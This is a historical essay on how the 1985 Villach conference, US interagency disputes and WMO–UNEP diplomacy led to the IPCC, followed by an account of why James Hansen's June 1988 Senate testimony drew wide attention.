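Jäger and Bolin thought that new evidence about trace gases had made the difference. A paper by the atmospheric scientist V. Ramanathan and colleagues reached the editors of SCOPE 29 near the end of their work. It provided strong evidence that methane, chlorofluorocarbons and other gases could together be about as important as carbon dioxide. Bruce remembered the finding as "the biggest buzz of the conference". Bolin wrote that climate change "suddenly" became much more urgent, and Jäger recalled realising that large changes could come within 30 to 50 years, which meant they could affect people already alive.

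The argument depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose carbon dioxide, rising steadily, would take 90 years to add a certain amount of heating. If other gases add half as much heating as carbon dioxide does, the total reaches that amount in 60 years. If they add as much as carbon dioxide does, it takes 45. SCOPE 29's estimate for the other gases was closer to half and the conference's was closer to an equal amount, but either would bring the problem forward by decades.

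Franz objects that the finding was not new. Scientists had published papers on the warming effect of gases other than carbon dioxide as early as 1975. In 1983 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences argued that research and policy should not concentrate only on carbon dioxide, and suggested that governments might agree more easily on the other gases. It still advised against limits on fossil fuels. In a paper written before June 1985, UNEP also described ozone loss and greenhouse warming as results of the same changes in trace gases.

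She also points out that later debate was almost entirely about carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. Cattle and rice fields produce methane, but ranchers and rice farmers did not join the argument over climate policy. In her view, the finding mattered mainly because it gave the scientists a justification for urgency.

That conflicts less with Jäger and Bolin than it first seems, because Franz's most striking evidence is about the amount of warming and they were talking about its date. Trace gases did not change the climate sensitivity, but sensitivity doesn't measure when a doubling will happen. A nearer date is also a good reason to burn less coal, even if methane brought it nearer.

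The participants may have made the date sound more immediate than it was. The year 2030 was an estimate of when greenhouse gases might reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide. The Earth would take longer to finish warming in response, and Charney's group had suspected that the oceans would delay visible warming by decades. But 2030 was close enough to affect a dam or sea wall that governments were planning in 1985, and many of the people at the conference worked on such projects.

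### A different group with different instructions

The participants attended in a personal capacity, so they did not need their governments' approval for what they signed. UNEP and WMO mostly chose scientists employed or contracted by governments, and ICSU mostly chose academics. Bruce told Franz that the organisers asked all the participants to "shed their national policy perspectives". Maunder, the only New Zealander invited, similarly recalls in *Villach and climate change* that they came as experts and did not necessarily share their governments' views.

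Independence from governments made a bold statement possible, and Franz gives it a lot of weight, but it cannot explain the timing. The experts at the 1979 World Climate Conference had also attended in a personal capacity, and UNEP, WMO and ICSU had also sponsored the cautious meeting of 1980.

The makeup of the 1985 group explains more. It included engineers, biologists and government scientists who had not worked mainly on climate. Some of them were surprised by how soon change might come, although specialists had been discussing trace gases for years. They were used to asking what a forecast meant for a river, a harvest or a coastline. Pier Vellinga, a Dutch coastal engineer who joined the work shortly after the conference, told Franz that even the lowest estimates would transform his whole field.

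Officials were starting to ask similar questions. A representative of the province of Alberta had asked Bruce whether the government was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought, since the area might simply be dry in future. Bruce could not answer this with the range for climate sensitivity. Many observers credit him with the conference's opening conclusion, that past climate was no longer a safe guide for long-term projects. This conclusion meant asking planners to reconsider decisions they were already making, a smaller step for cautious scientists than asking countries to burn less coal.

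Much of this evidence comes from interviews that Franz held in 1997, when the participants knew how important the issue had become. They may have remembered being more surprised than they were. But the written conclusions support their account, because they begin with irrigation, farming and coastal engineering rather than the atmosphere.

The sponsors also pushed for policy. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP urged the participants to recommend an international committee on greenhouse gases and encouraged debate about the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped the conference would provide a first basis for national and international policy. Donald Smith of WMO asked for less, mainly a clear statement of current knowledge and guidance for research. The scientists then recommended much of what Tolba had requested. They were free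 to refuse, but they had come to write recommendations and were unlikely to ignore the head of the organisation that had paid for most of the study.

### The ozone convention

Tolba had just had some success with another atmospheric problem. In March 1985, after several years of discussions UNEP had helped organise, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Peter Usher, who represented UNEP in the ozone negotiations, told Franz that the organisation had found a role as a broker of treaties and wanted to keep it. Tolba chose climate change as the next subject.

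The convention did not restrict any chemical. The American Institute of Physics calls it "a toothless expression of hopes" that nevertheless created a framework for later agreements. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals only in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after Villach. The convention still encouraged scientists in 1985 because it showed that governments would start negotiating about a global danger while scientists were still studying it. A framework convention was also a modest enough first step to suggest for climate.

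Scientists had also recently discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and All Our Yesterdays reports the view that this gave atmospheric scientists the credibility and access to make a push on carbon dioxide worth trying. The participants pointed out that reducing chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone and trap heat, would slow warming, and that burning less coal and oil to prevent acid rain would also reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Governments could therefore start addressing climate change through measures they already had other reasons to consider.

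Most people who made formal statements at Villach mentioned such links. The ozone negotiations had given them a reason to think that advice about global warming might be useful, though they had not learned from the negotiations how much the Earth would warm.

### Thomas Malone changes his mind

Thomas Malone, an American scientist, had followed the subject for years. He joined a WMO panel on climate in 1975 and took part in the Academy's 1983 study. The physicist William Nierenberg chaired the study's committee, though Franz says Malone did.

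Nierenberg's committee favored waiting because its members thought forecasts of emissions and climate were too uncertain and doubted that governments could agree on a remedy. Controlling carbon dioxide would require a policy that all the major nations accepted, and the committee found few successful environmental treaties, the most prominent being the nuclear test ban. It cited whaling, acid rain and the ozone layer as problems on which even modest progress took decades. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the committee's report that there was a "negligible" chance of the Soviet Union, China and the United States agreeing to fair and lasting restrictions on fossil fuels.

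In 1984 Malone explained the uncertainties to Congress and recommended "caution not panic". Other witnesses were already more willing to involve governments. That year the astronomer Carl Sagan told a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees that the problem belonged in "some large international forum", according to the newspaper report *Global temperature may be rising*. Sagan did not specialize in the carbon cycle or climate models, so his greater readiness to act did not come from knowing more about them than Malone's colleagues did.

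At Villach the next year, Malone announced that he was reversing his position and now wanted governments to begin the "long, tedious and sensitive" work of drafting a treaty covering energy as well as greenhouse gases. He described the role of trace gases as a surprise and the most important development of the previous decade, because they might bring serious consequences several decades sooner. He also mentioned better climate models and new work on ecosystems. He added that people increasingly understood that human activities could change the whole planet, and he took the ozone agreement as a sign of this.

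Franz doubts that trace gases fully explain Malone's reversal, since the 1983 report had covered them and still advised caution. Malone's own account deserves some weight, and Ramanathan's paper had strengthened the evidence since then. But stronger evidence about methane answered only one of the committee's two objections. The other was that governments would not agree, and the ozone convention showed that they could. In 1983 the committee had cited ozone as an example of how slowly diplomacy moved, but by 1985 Malone was citing it as a reason to begin.

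His knowledge of the climate had therefore changed less than his judgement of what governments might do. He is only one person, and he was speaking at the end of a conference whose most active sponsor wanted a convention. But he had publicly defended the cautious position about a year earlier, so he had more to lose by changing his mind than a newcomer would have.

The same evidence did not persuade everyone. Participants from the US Department of Energy thought the uncertainties were still too great and wanted a weaker statement. Better measurements could have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it, because the two sides also differed over how much risk to accept. Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist who favoured action as a form of insurance, told the Senate in 1988 that the choice depended on whether people were more afraid of rapid change or of spending money to guard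 against it, and that science could not decide this for them.

The conference's leaders made little effort to publicise their conclusions, and the press ignored them. But the officials from the Department of Energy went home and complained loudly that the group at Villach was not representative enough to set the terms of international action. Franz believes their complaints brought the conference more attention in the United States than it would otherwise have received. In 1986 UNEP, WMO and ICSU nevertheless gave the scientists the expert committee they had asked for, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

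## Who created the IPCC, and what part did scientists play?

Governments created the IPCC through WMO and UNEP, after an American proposal that grew out of a disagreement inside the Reagan administration. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP started the process by pressing for a climate treaty soon after the 1985 Villach conference. The scientists at Villach had asked for regular assessments, but not for a panel whose members would be governments.

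Scientists had more influence over the panel's design. Several people who had moved from research into administration worked on the plans in 1987 and 1988 and borrowed from scientific programmes they had known earlier in their careers.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

The AGGG, the expert committee that followed Villach, first met in Geneva on 1 and 2 July 1986. The Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare chaired it. The other members included Bert Bolin, the modeller Syukuro Manabe, the Soviet atmospheric physicist Georgy Golitsyn, the Egyptian ecologist Mohamed Kassas and Gordon Goodman, who ran the Beijer Institute, an environmental research centre in Stockholm.

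Agrawala counts only these six, two from each sponsor. But Potter (1986), in *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, also lists the American geographer Gilbert White. Seven is probably right, since Thomas Potter directed WMO's climate programme department and wrote his notice the same year.

The members planned to review studies of greenhouse gases every two years and to assess periodically how fast the gases were increasing and with what effects. They endorsed the estimates from Villach and suggested using energy more efficiently and replacing chlorofluorocarbons. They also wanted a way to tell a wide audience about new findings.

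They had little means of doing any of this. Bolin told Agrawala in 1997 that he had been "very ambivalent" about the group because it had "no money and no muscle". Goodman eventually persuaded the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, to pay for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. Many AGGG members were too busy to have much influence on the workshops, so the proposals for limits on warming came mostly from people the three sponsors had not appointed.

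The group's distance from governments was a bigger problem. Its members didn't have to report to national governments, or even to the governing bodies of WMO, UNEP and ICSU. One observer compared them to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations. Officials who would have to design a climate policy had no say in what the group studied and often didn't know what it was doing.

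Money probably mattered less, since the IPCC was also cheap. In 1997 it had fewer than eight professional staff, and its experts worked without pay. The difference was that governments nominated many of those experts, sent delegates to its meetings and approved its conclusions.

American officials were discussing an intergovernmental alternative during 1986, when the AGGG, the small expert group set up under WMO and UNEP, had barely begun work. They can't have been reacting to a long record of failure, and seem instead to have disliked the kind of group it was. The AGGG met for the last time in 1990, the year the IPCC completed its first assessment.

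### Tolba's letter to George Shultz

After Villach, Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about a climate convention. He also wrote to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and urged the United States to act. He had good reason to approach the Americans first, because their country emitted more greenhouse gases than any other and gave the most money to the United Nations. It also had no settled climate policy. According to the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, the American officials at Villach in 1985 had gone without instructions.

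The job of answering Tolba went to the Policy Board of the National Climate Program, where federal agencies discussed climate research. Congress had created the board in the National Climate Program Act of 1978, so by 1986 the agencies already had a place to argue about a treaty.

Two officials who took part in the argument later described it. Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, report that most of the agencies opposed negotiating a convention. The main positions were:

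- The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report as a basis for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department, which had worked closely together on ozone, liked the idea of a convention. They suggested that governments should first carry out their own scientific assessment, since the existing evidence conflicted.
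- Senior officials in the administration thought the evidence too incomplete and contradictory to justify policies that would probably be expensive.

The government's own advisers had contributed to the confusion. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences advised caution in a report, while an EPA study, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, raised the possibility of a catastrophe. Hecht and Tirpak compare the first report to a flashing yellow light and the second to a flashing red one.

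Agrawala suggests that rivalry may also explain some of the Department of Energy's hostility. The department was preparing its own assessment of climate change while Bolin and his colleagues worked on SCOPE 29, the study behind the Villach conference, and the two projects competed for many of the same scientists. Department officials tried to promote their assessment at Villach, with limited success. The department also had obvious reasons to be wary of a treaty that might restrict coal and oil.

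The agencies eventually agreed to propose an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get an assessment by official experts. Opponents of a treaty could postpone any decision until the assessment was complete. The EPA and the State Department would get other governments involved, which they hoped would make a treaty easier to negotiate later.

Hecht and Tirpak say that some agencies clearly supported the idea to "buy time", while others saw it as a way to build agreement, as scientific assessments had done for ozone. The two attended the discussion and say they have a clear record of it. When they published their account, both worked for the EPA, which had favoured a convention, so they may have been quick to see delay as their opponents' motive. But their own side had also accepted the compromise they describe.

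Some officials also distrusted Tolba. He had dominated the ozone negotiations and antagonised several of America's allies in Latin America. Agrawala reports that both WMO and the United States wanted to keep him from gaining the same control over climate. They could not easily leave UNEP out because WMO knew little about policy, so the Americans proposed that the two organisations run the new body jointly.

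ICSU, the scientists' own international organisation, had helped to run the Villach conference and appoint the AGGG, but it dropped out and had no formal part in the IPCC. It was more interested in research than in policy, and a federation of scientific bodies was an awkward sponsor for a panel of governments. Tolba had wanted a treaty and had provoked the Americans into making a proposal, but they offered another assessment instead.

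### How the "mechanism" became a panel

In May 1987 WMO's Congress, the assembly of its member governments, asked its Executive Council to arrange "appropriate mechanisms" for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later the council asked WMO's secretary-general to work with Tolba to set up an intergovernmental mechanism for assessing the size, timing and impact of climate change. American officials strongly influenced both resolutions. UNEP's governing body soon gave its support.

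Nobody had yet decided what the mechanism would look like. Much of the planning took place in Washington, where officials from several agencies exchanged drafts. Alan Hecht, a specialist in past climates who had become a government official, worked on one draft at the National Climate Program Office with Bo Döös. Döös had edited SCOPE 29, the Villach study, with Bolin, and was now helping the American government plan the body that would take over from the Villach scientists.

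The resulting American proposal called for representatives of the countries that contributed most to "various aspects" of climate change, with every region adequately represented. International organisations would attend only as observers. These rules put governments in charge, much as they had been on the 1970s weather panel that Döös used as his model.

The evidence for Döös's influence comes largely from Döös, whom Agrawala interviewed in 1997. Agrawala says only that the proposal "bears some resemblance" to the eventual IPCC. Döös probably supplied a useful precedent at the right moment, but someone else might have suggested an intergovernmental panel if he hadn't, because the agencies had already decided on an intergovernmental body.

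The United States never formally submitted the proposal, partly because its representative at WMO resisted it. WMO officials already knew about the drafts and took them up with UNEP instead. On 25 March 1988 WMO's secretary-general, Godwin Obasi, sent governments a slightly modified version and asked whether they wished to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". He wanted the panel to include the largest emitters, countries with scientific expertise and a fair selection from every region, but also to be small enough to work effectively. These aims soon proved incompatible, and in 1989 the panel gave up on a small core membership so that more developing countries could take part.

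N. Sundararaman had a clearer influence on what the panel would study. He was a scientist on loan to WMO from the US Federal Aviation Administration. He had begun his career between 1971 and 1975 on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, an American study prompted by the debate over whether supersonic aircraft would harm the upper atmosphere. The programme had looked at the consequences of the problem as well as the physics, and Sundararaman thought an assessment of climate change should do the same. He reportedly pressed this view on his former colleagues in American agencies. He also helped to draft the WMO council's 1987 resolution, which included the impact of climate change. In May 1988 he became secretary of the IPCC.

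If the panel had assessed only the physical science, governments would have learned little about what they could do. Still, there were reasonable arguments for this narrower scope. Scientists could estimate warming more confidently than its effects on farms and coasts, and they knew even less about the cost of reducing emissions. The panel could also have worked faster and more cheaply, and governments might have found its conclusions harder to dispute.

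In the summer of 1988, WMO and UNEP expanded the panel's task to include possible responses, which the 1987 resolution had not mentioned. In October, Malta proposed that the United Nations General Assembly also ask the panel to consider what a climate convention might contain. Sundararaman's papers for the first session discussed whether this work required three working groups or five.

The panel met for the first time in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988. In his opening speech, Tolba suggested three groups, on science, impacts and responses, and most delegations agreed. They gave Malta's legal questions to the responses group. The Americans had wanted to limit Tolba's control, but he still decided much of the panel's structure.

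American agencies had argued about which group their country should lead. The scientific agencies, including NASA, wanted the group on science, while the State Department and the EPA wanted the one on responses. The State Department and the EPA won, so Fred Bernthal of the State Department led the responses group.

### Did the events of 1988 lead to the IPCC?

In a common account, the workshops of 1987 led to the creation of the IPCC a year later. Michael Oppenheimer, an American atmospheric scientist who took part in the workshops, wrote in 1989 that the Bellagio report provided a basis for the recommendations of a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, which in turn gave impetus to the formation of the IPCC. *The Controlled Panel*, on the blog thegoodclimate, adds the hot summer of 1988, James Hansen's testimony to Congress and the success of the ozone negotiations, and says the IPCC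 was "forced into existence" by the resulting political momentum.

Agrawala replies that the process had begun in 1986. The order of events mostly supports him:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | American agencies discuss Tolba's letter and agree on an "intergovernmental mechanism" |
| May–June 1987 | WMO's Congress and Executive Council pass their resolutions |
| September and November 1987 | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio |
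| 25 March 1988 | Obasi invites governments to join the panel |
| June 1988 | Hansen testifies to Congress; the Toronto conference takes place |
| Summer 1988 | WMO and UNEP add possible responses to the panel's work |
| November 1988 | The panel's first session |

The Toronto conference and Hansen's testimony came a year after the WMO resolutions and three months after the invitation to governments, so they could not have caused either. The workshops at Villach and Bellagio took place before the invitation but after WMO had asked for an intergovernmental body. Neither Agrawala nor Hecht and Tirpak describe the workshops as an influence on the officials planning that body.

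Agrawala goes further and says that these later events "clearly had no role" in the decision to set up the IPCC. That is right about the decision to have a panel, but less certain about what the panel was asked to do. Governments had asked in 1987 for an assessment of climate change and its impact. They added responses to climate change, and then a possible convention, to the panel's task while public interest was rising fastest. The heat and the Toronto conference may have made this expansion easier, although Agrawala mentions no direct link.

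Interest in the subject also affected how seriously governments took the panel, since they could have sent a few junior officials to Geneva and ignored what it wrote. Agrawala accepts that the events of 1988 may have raised interest in the IPCC once it existed. The Toronto conference may also have helped the panel get its chairman. According to thegoodclimate, Obasi and James Bruce, who had chaired the Villach conference and was now at WMO, persuaded Bolin in Toronto to take the role.

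### Did governments take control from scientists?

Some writers see the IPCC mainly as a takeover by governments. Scientists at Villach had made recommendations without asking their governments' permission, and three years later governments had a panel of their own. The International Science Council says policymakers wanted an official group "under the direct control of representatives appointed by each nation". *The Controlled Panel* says more bluntly that governments wanted scientists back in "the cages they had briefly escaped from".

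There is good evidence that control was one of the motives. In *Origin and Design*, a 2022 chapter on the panel's history, Skodvin thinks the United States probably wanted more influence over any decision to limit emissions. In 1988 governments had no other international body in which to negotiate climate policy, so they were likely to discuss it inside the IPCC. Skodvin cites research by Haas and McCabe, who found that the United States used its leadership of the panel's group on responses to argue that its existing policies were working and that further action was not urgent.

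Governments gained less control over the science. They approved the short summaries for policymakers, eventually under a formal rule that every line needed their consent. Scientists wrote the much longer underlying reports, which governments reviewed but did not approve line by line. The panel had no formal rules about who should review drafts of the first assessment. The scientists in John Houghton's group largely followed the practice of a scientific journal, but with many more reviewers.

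Agrawala suggests that scientists kept this independence because the panel's creators disagreed. WMO, UNEP, the American agencies and other governments wanted different things, and none of them could run the panel alone. They could all accept a respected scientist, Bolin, as chairman. His presence encouraged other good scientists to join, which made the panel harder for any government to pressure. Agrawala thinks that a more united group of founders, or a bureaucrat as chairman, might have produced a much less credible panel. This is speculative, but it fits how the proposal came about.

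Approving the summaries could be miserable. When delegates met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to complete the first assessment, they finished at four in the morning, a day late. A British diplomat recalled that most of them had left their seats to gather at the front and shout at each other. Oil-producing countries tended to emphasise uncertainty, and small islands wanted stronger warnings. The resulting language was more cautious than the statements from Villach, Bellagio and Toronto, but governments had accepted it.

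Jean Ripert, a senior French diplomat, thought this involvement was the panel's great advantage. He led the IPCC's special committee on developing countries, according to the organisation chart from its first assessment, and then chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention until 1993. He told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental nature had educated many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate. He said the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC.

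The panel reached many governments that earlier meetings had not. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended its first session in 1988, and by 1990 the number had risen to 48. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on 85 trips so that experts from developing countries could attend meetings. Bolin considered their participation essential. When the American scientist Stephen Schneider questioned the need for yet another assessment, Bolin replied that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part.

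The panel also helped with the negotiations. Houghton's group reported that if emissions continued as usual, the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Agrawala says most accounts treat this statement as very influential. The group on responses discussed possible elements of a convention, which gave negotiators something to start from. In December 1990 the General Assembly accepted the IPCC's report and set up a negotiating committee, which began work in February 1991. In June 1992, 154 countries signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro.

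Hecht and Tirpak agree that the scientific report triggered the negotiations. Their view is especially credible because they had seen some agencies support the panel in the hope of slowing a convention.

Agrawala treats Ripert as a fairly neutral witness because he was not a scientist and France had little at stake. But Ripert had worked for the IPCC and chaired the negotiations, so he was likely to think well of both. His "definitely" is also too strong. Governments already had the ozone convention as a model. In December 1989, before the IPCC finished its first report, they approved the Rio conference, which gave negotiators a deadline. Hecht and Tirpak say the United States reversed its attitude to a convention after the 1988 presidential election. So some sort of climate convention might well have followed without the IPCC, though probably later or with fewer countries.

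Not every government trusted the panel. Brazil and Mexico thought developing countries had too little influence in it, and saw climate change as a question of economic development as well as science. Tolba had hoped to have a small task force prepare the convention, as he had done for ozone. Brazil and Mexico pressed for the General Assembly to take charge instead, and the United States eventually supported them.

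An early climate treaty was unlikely even without the IPCC, which some American officials had hoped would delay one. Agrawala believes that the scientific case for a basic climate convention in 1985 was at least as strong as the case for the ozone convention had been. But influential governments had supported action on ozone and acid rain before those treaties were negotiated, and no such coalition existed for climate. Serious limits on emissions would also have affected energy use throughout every economy.

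The officials who wanted to avoid expensive commitments did better in the end. The European Community wanted firm targets and dates for reducing emissions. George Bush's senior advisers refused, mainly because they feared the cost and doubted that the evidence justified it. The convention set a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The IPCC helped bring governments to the negotiations but had much less effect on what they would promise.

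### US participation in 2026

US government agencies were the first to propose an intergovernmental panel, but on 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump directed the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. These include the IPCC and the 1992 convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), says that all federal departments and agencies must stop taking part in these bodies and funding them.

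The panel is working on its seventh assessment, but in October 2026 governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the three main reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that some want all three in time for a United Nations review of climate action in 2028, while others want the reports on impacts and on reducing emissions to come out afterwards. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in the second group. The meeting also left the panel with a "serious funding crisis".

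This dispute goes back to 2024, before the American withdrawal, and has more to do with the 1980s decision to make governments the panel's members than with the withdrawal. Agrawala warned in 1997 that one or two governments could hold up the whole process when everyone had to agree, and he suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries instead. In early December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027, so work on the reports can go on, but they again put off deciding when to publish them, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

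## Why did James Hansen's 1988 testimony draw attention when earlier testimony had not?

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, and the next day he was on the front page of the *New York Times*. He had shown the same committee much of the same evidence the previous November, and hardly anyone had noticed. By June the United States was in a severe drought, Hansen had decided to speak more bluntly, and Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado had made sure that the press would come.

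The drought probably mattered most, but it doesn't by itself explain why Hansen made bigger headlines than the five other witnesses who testified in the same hot room that afternoon. One of them was Syukuro Manabe, whom Hansen considered the more accomplished scientist.

### From Venus to the Earth

Hansen studied physics, mathematics and astronomy at the University of Iowa and finished his doctorate in 1967, according to his CV (Hansen 2024). He wrote his thesis on the atmosphere of Venus, then moved to NASA's Goddard Institute in New York, where he studied the planet's clouds and proposed a spacecraft experiment. This work taught him how gases and particles absorb and scatter radiation. In the 1970s he turned to the same problem on Earth.

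In Weart's *Interview of James Hansen* (2000), Hansen said he had no interest in communicating with the public and no gift for it. He once tried to write an article about Venus for a broader audience but never finished it. As a young researcher, he heard that Carl Sagan had failed to get tenure at Harvard, and he and a friend presumed that Sagan's taste for publicity was partly to blame.

Around 1977 Hansen began combining records from weather stations to estimate the temperature of the whole Earth. He found that stations up to roughly 1,000 kilometres apart tended to warm and cool together, so a single station could represent a large region. He could then include the Southern Hemisphere, which had few stations and which earlier estimates had left out.

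He used the results in a 1981 paper in *Science*. Both *Science* and *Nature* had sent back earlier versions, mainly because they were far too long. Hansen and his colleagues compared the temperature record with a simple model of a single column of air. They expected the Earth to warm during the 1980s and thought the effect of carbon dioxide should start to stand out from natural variation by about 2000. They also raised the possibility that the Northwest Passage, the icy sea route through the Canadian Arctic, would eventually open.

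A few days before publication, Hansen sent a copy of the paper to Walter Sullivan, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, who wrote about it on the front page. Hansen thought the publicity cost him funding. His NASA grant was running out, and an official at the Department of Energy had promised to take over the funding, but the official's successor did not follow through. In a 2007 Frontline interview, Hansen said the Reagan administration disliked attention to a problem with such large implications for the fossil fuel industry.

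The department may have had other reasons, since several people who knew the subject disliked the paper. Michael MacCracken, who had complained in 1975 that federal scientists were neglecting carbon dioxide, criticised it in a letter to *Science*. Ichtiaque Rasool, who had got Hansen his job, attacked it too, and Hansen took him to be saying that the team wanted more funding, which it did not get.

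### Three hearings that few people noticed

The publicity that may have led Hansen to lose his funding also got him invited to Congress. In early 1982 he testified at a hearing held to stop the Department of Energy from ending its carbon dioxide research. He brought three graphs, each from a recent paper. One came from the *Science* article, and another showed that the sea had risen by 12 to 15 centimetres in a century. The third showed that other trace gases had recently added about as much heating as carbon dioxide. Scientists at Villach treated this as exciting news three years later.

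After the hearing, a congressional staffer offered to send Hansen's research proposal to the department with a sign of interest from Congress. Hansen declined because he doubted that political help would work for long, and he got no funding.

Hansen testified again in 1986. At about this time, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviewed testimony by government employees, wanted changes to a statement he had submitted. He refused to make them and appeared as a private citizen instead.

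On 9 November 1987, Hansen spoke to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. By then he had replaced his model of a single column of air with a better one, a general circulation model, and he showed early versions of the figures and maps he would use in June 1988. The day was cold and rainy, and the hearing drew little attention.

Journalists were already interested in the subject. In January 1987 Wallace Broecker, the Columbia geochemist, had told senators that he came as "sort of the prophet" and that harsh changes were coming whatever laws they passed. *Time* put global warming on its cover in October. But reporters had no particular reason to write about the November hearing that week, and they had even less reason to write about Thomas Malone's cautious testimony in 1984.

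### Did Wirth choose the date and open the windows?

After the November hearing, Hansen talked to a member of the committee's staff and to Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist who had known him since the early 1980s. They discussed holding the next hearing in summer, when people would be more likely to care. David Harwood, one of Wirth's aides, told Grist that Wirth's staff had agreed to look for a time when Washington would be very hot.

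In a 2007 Frontline interview, Timothy Wirth said his office had asked the Weather Bureau which summer day had been the hottest in past years and scheduled the hearing for that date. He also said his staff had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work.

Wirth withdrew the story in 2015. The *Washington Post* then reported that the hearing was scheduled to fit a bill's timetable and that the heat was a coincidence. David Lipsky, in the notes to his book *The Parrot and the Igloo*, suspects that Wirth retracted the story because opponents of climate policy were using it to accuse politicians of manipulation. Lipsky points out that Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth had chosen the date, 23 June, months in advance because it was the anniversary of Washington's hottest day.

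Schneider's book shows that Wirth did not invent this part of the story for television, but it does not show that the story is true. Washington set its record of 106 °F in July 1930, whereas Wirth in 2007 remembered the hottest date as 6 or 9 June. The story about the windows is even more doubtful, because the accounts of it date from 2007 or later and Wirth, who told it, has retracted it. The preference for a summer hearing is much better established, since Hansen, Harwood and several journalists describe it. Nobody could have known months in advance that the hearing would fall during a historic drought.

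The staging that certainly took place was more ordinary. The day before the hearing, Hansen called Pomerance to make sure reporters would come, because he was going to make "a pretty strong statement", as he recalls in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs (Hansen, 2021). Wirth told journalists to expect something major. Shortly before the hearing, he read Hansen's text and moved him to the front of the programme in case the cameras left early. About fifteen cameras were there. It was 98 or 101 °F outside, depending on the account, and the television lights made the room hotter.

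### What Hansen claimed

Hansen began with three conclusions, which Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, put in roughly these terms:

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since people began measuring its temperature.
2. The warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. According to his computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the probability of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

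Hansen's famous 99 percent figure expressed his confidence that the Earth's warming was real and not a chance fluctuation. He claimed only "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases were the cause.

His calculation was simple. Global temperature varies from year to year, and a typical departure from its thirty-year average (the standard deviation) was 0.13 °C. By 1988 the Earth had warmed by about 0.4 °C, or

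0.4 / 0.13 ≈ 3 standard deviations.

If temperatures vary randomly along a bell curve, a departure this large should occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But thirty years of data show how much the climate varies from year to year and reveal little about natural changes that take a century, so Hansen needed other evidence about the cause. Satellites had found only small changes in sunlight, and volcanic eruptions cooled the Earth for just a few years. The upper atmosphere was also cooling while the surface warmed. Extra carbon dioxide should produce that pattern, whereas a brighter sun should warm both.

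He was equally careful about heat waves, at least in writing. For each place, he classed the ten hottest summers from 1951 to 1980 as "hot", so the chance of a hot summer in that period was about 33 percent. He estimated that the chance had risen to between 40 and 60 percent by the late 1980s. He planned to explain this on television that Sunday with two large dice, using red sides to represent hot summers. The die for the old climate had two red sides, and the die for the end of the century had four.

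Hansen told Weart that his message in 1988 did not differ much from his earlier testimony. He had data from several more very warm months, and a journal had accepted the paper describing his simulations. The main change since the previous November was his plain statement that the greenhouse effect had arrived.

Hansen said his most quoted line to a reporter after the hearing. He had written it on a separate sheet during his taxi ride but forgot to use it in his testimony. When Philip Shabecoff of the *New York Times* asked him how much warming would prove that humans were responsible, Hansen replied that there was no magic number, but that it was "time to stop waffling so much". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *James Hansen, whose Senate testimony made waves in 1988, was right* (2023) is one of many later accounts that place the line in the hearing.

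### How the drought changed the story

The drought was already national news when Hansen testified. The government had declared emergencies in about thirty states, and low water on the Mississippi had stranded more than a thousand barges near Memphis. Two days before the hearing, temperatures had passed 90 °F in nearly every state outside Alaska, Hawaii and northern New England, according to AccuWeather. Newspapers were also full of reports about damage to the ozone layer, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Greenhouse Effect'* (1988) recalled that September, so readers had recent evidence that pollution could alter the whole atmosphere.

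Hansen and the other witnesses agreed that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. The version of its original report that the Associated Press (2018) republished has this point in the opening sentence. Most other journalists were less careful. NBC showed Hansen's testimony that evening and linked it to the drought the next day. Hansen recalls that most stories, including those on television, presented him as blaming the drought on greenhouse gases. He thought Shabecoff's article in the *Times* was an exception, but Shabecoff applied the 99 percent figure to the cause of the warming as well as to its existence.

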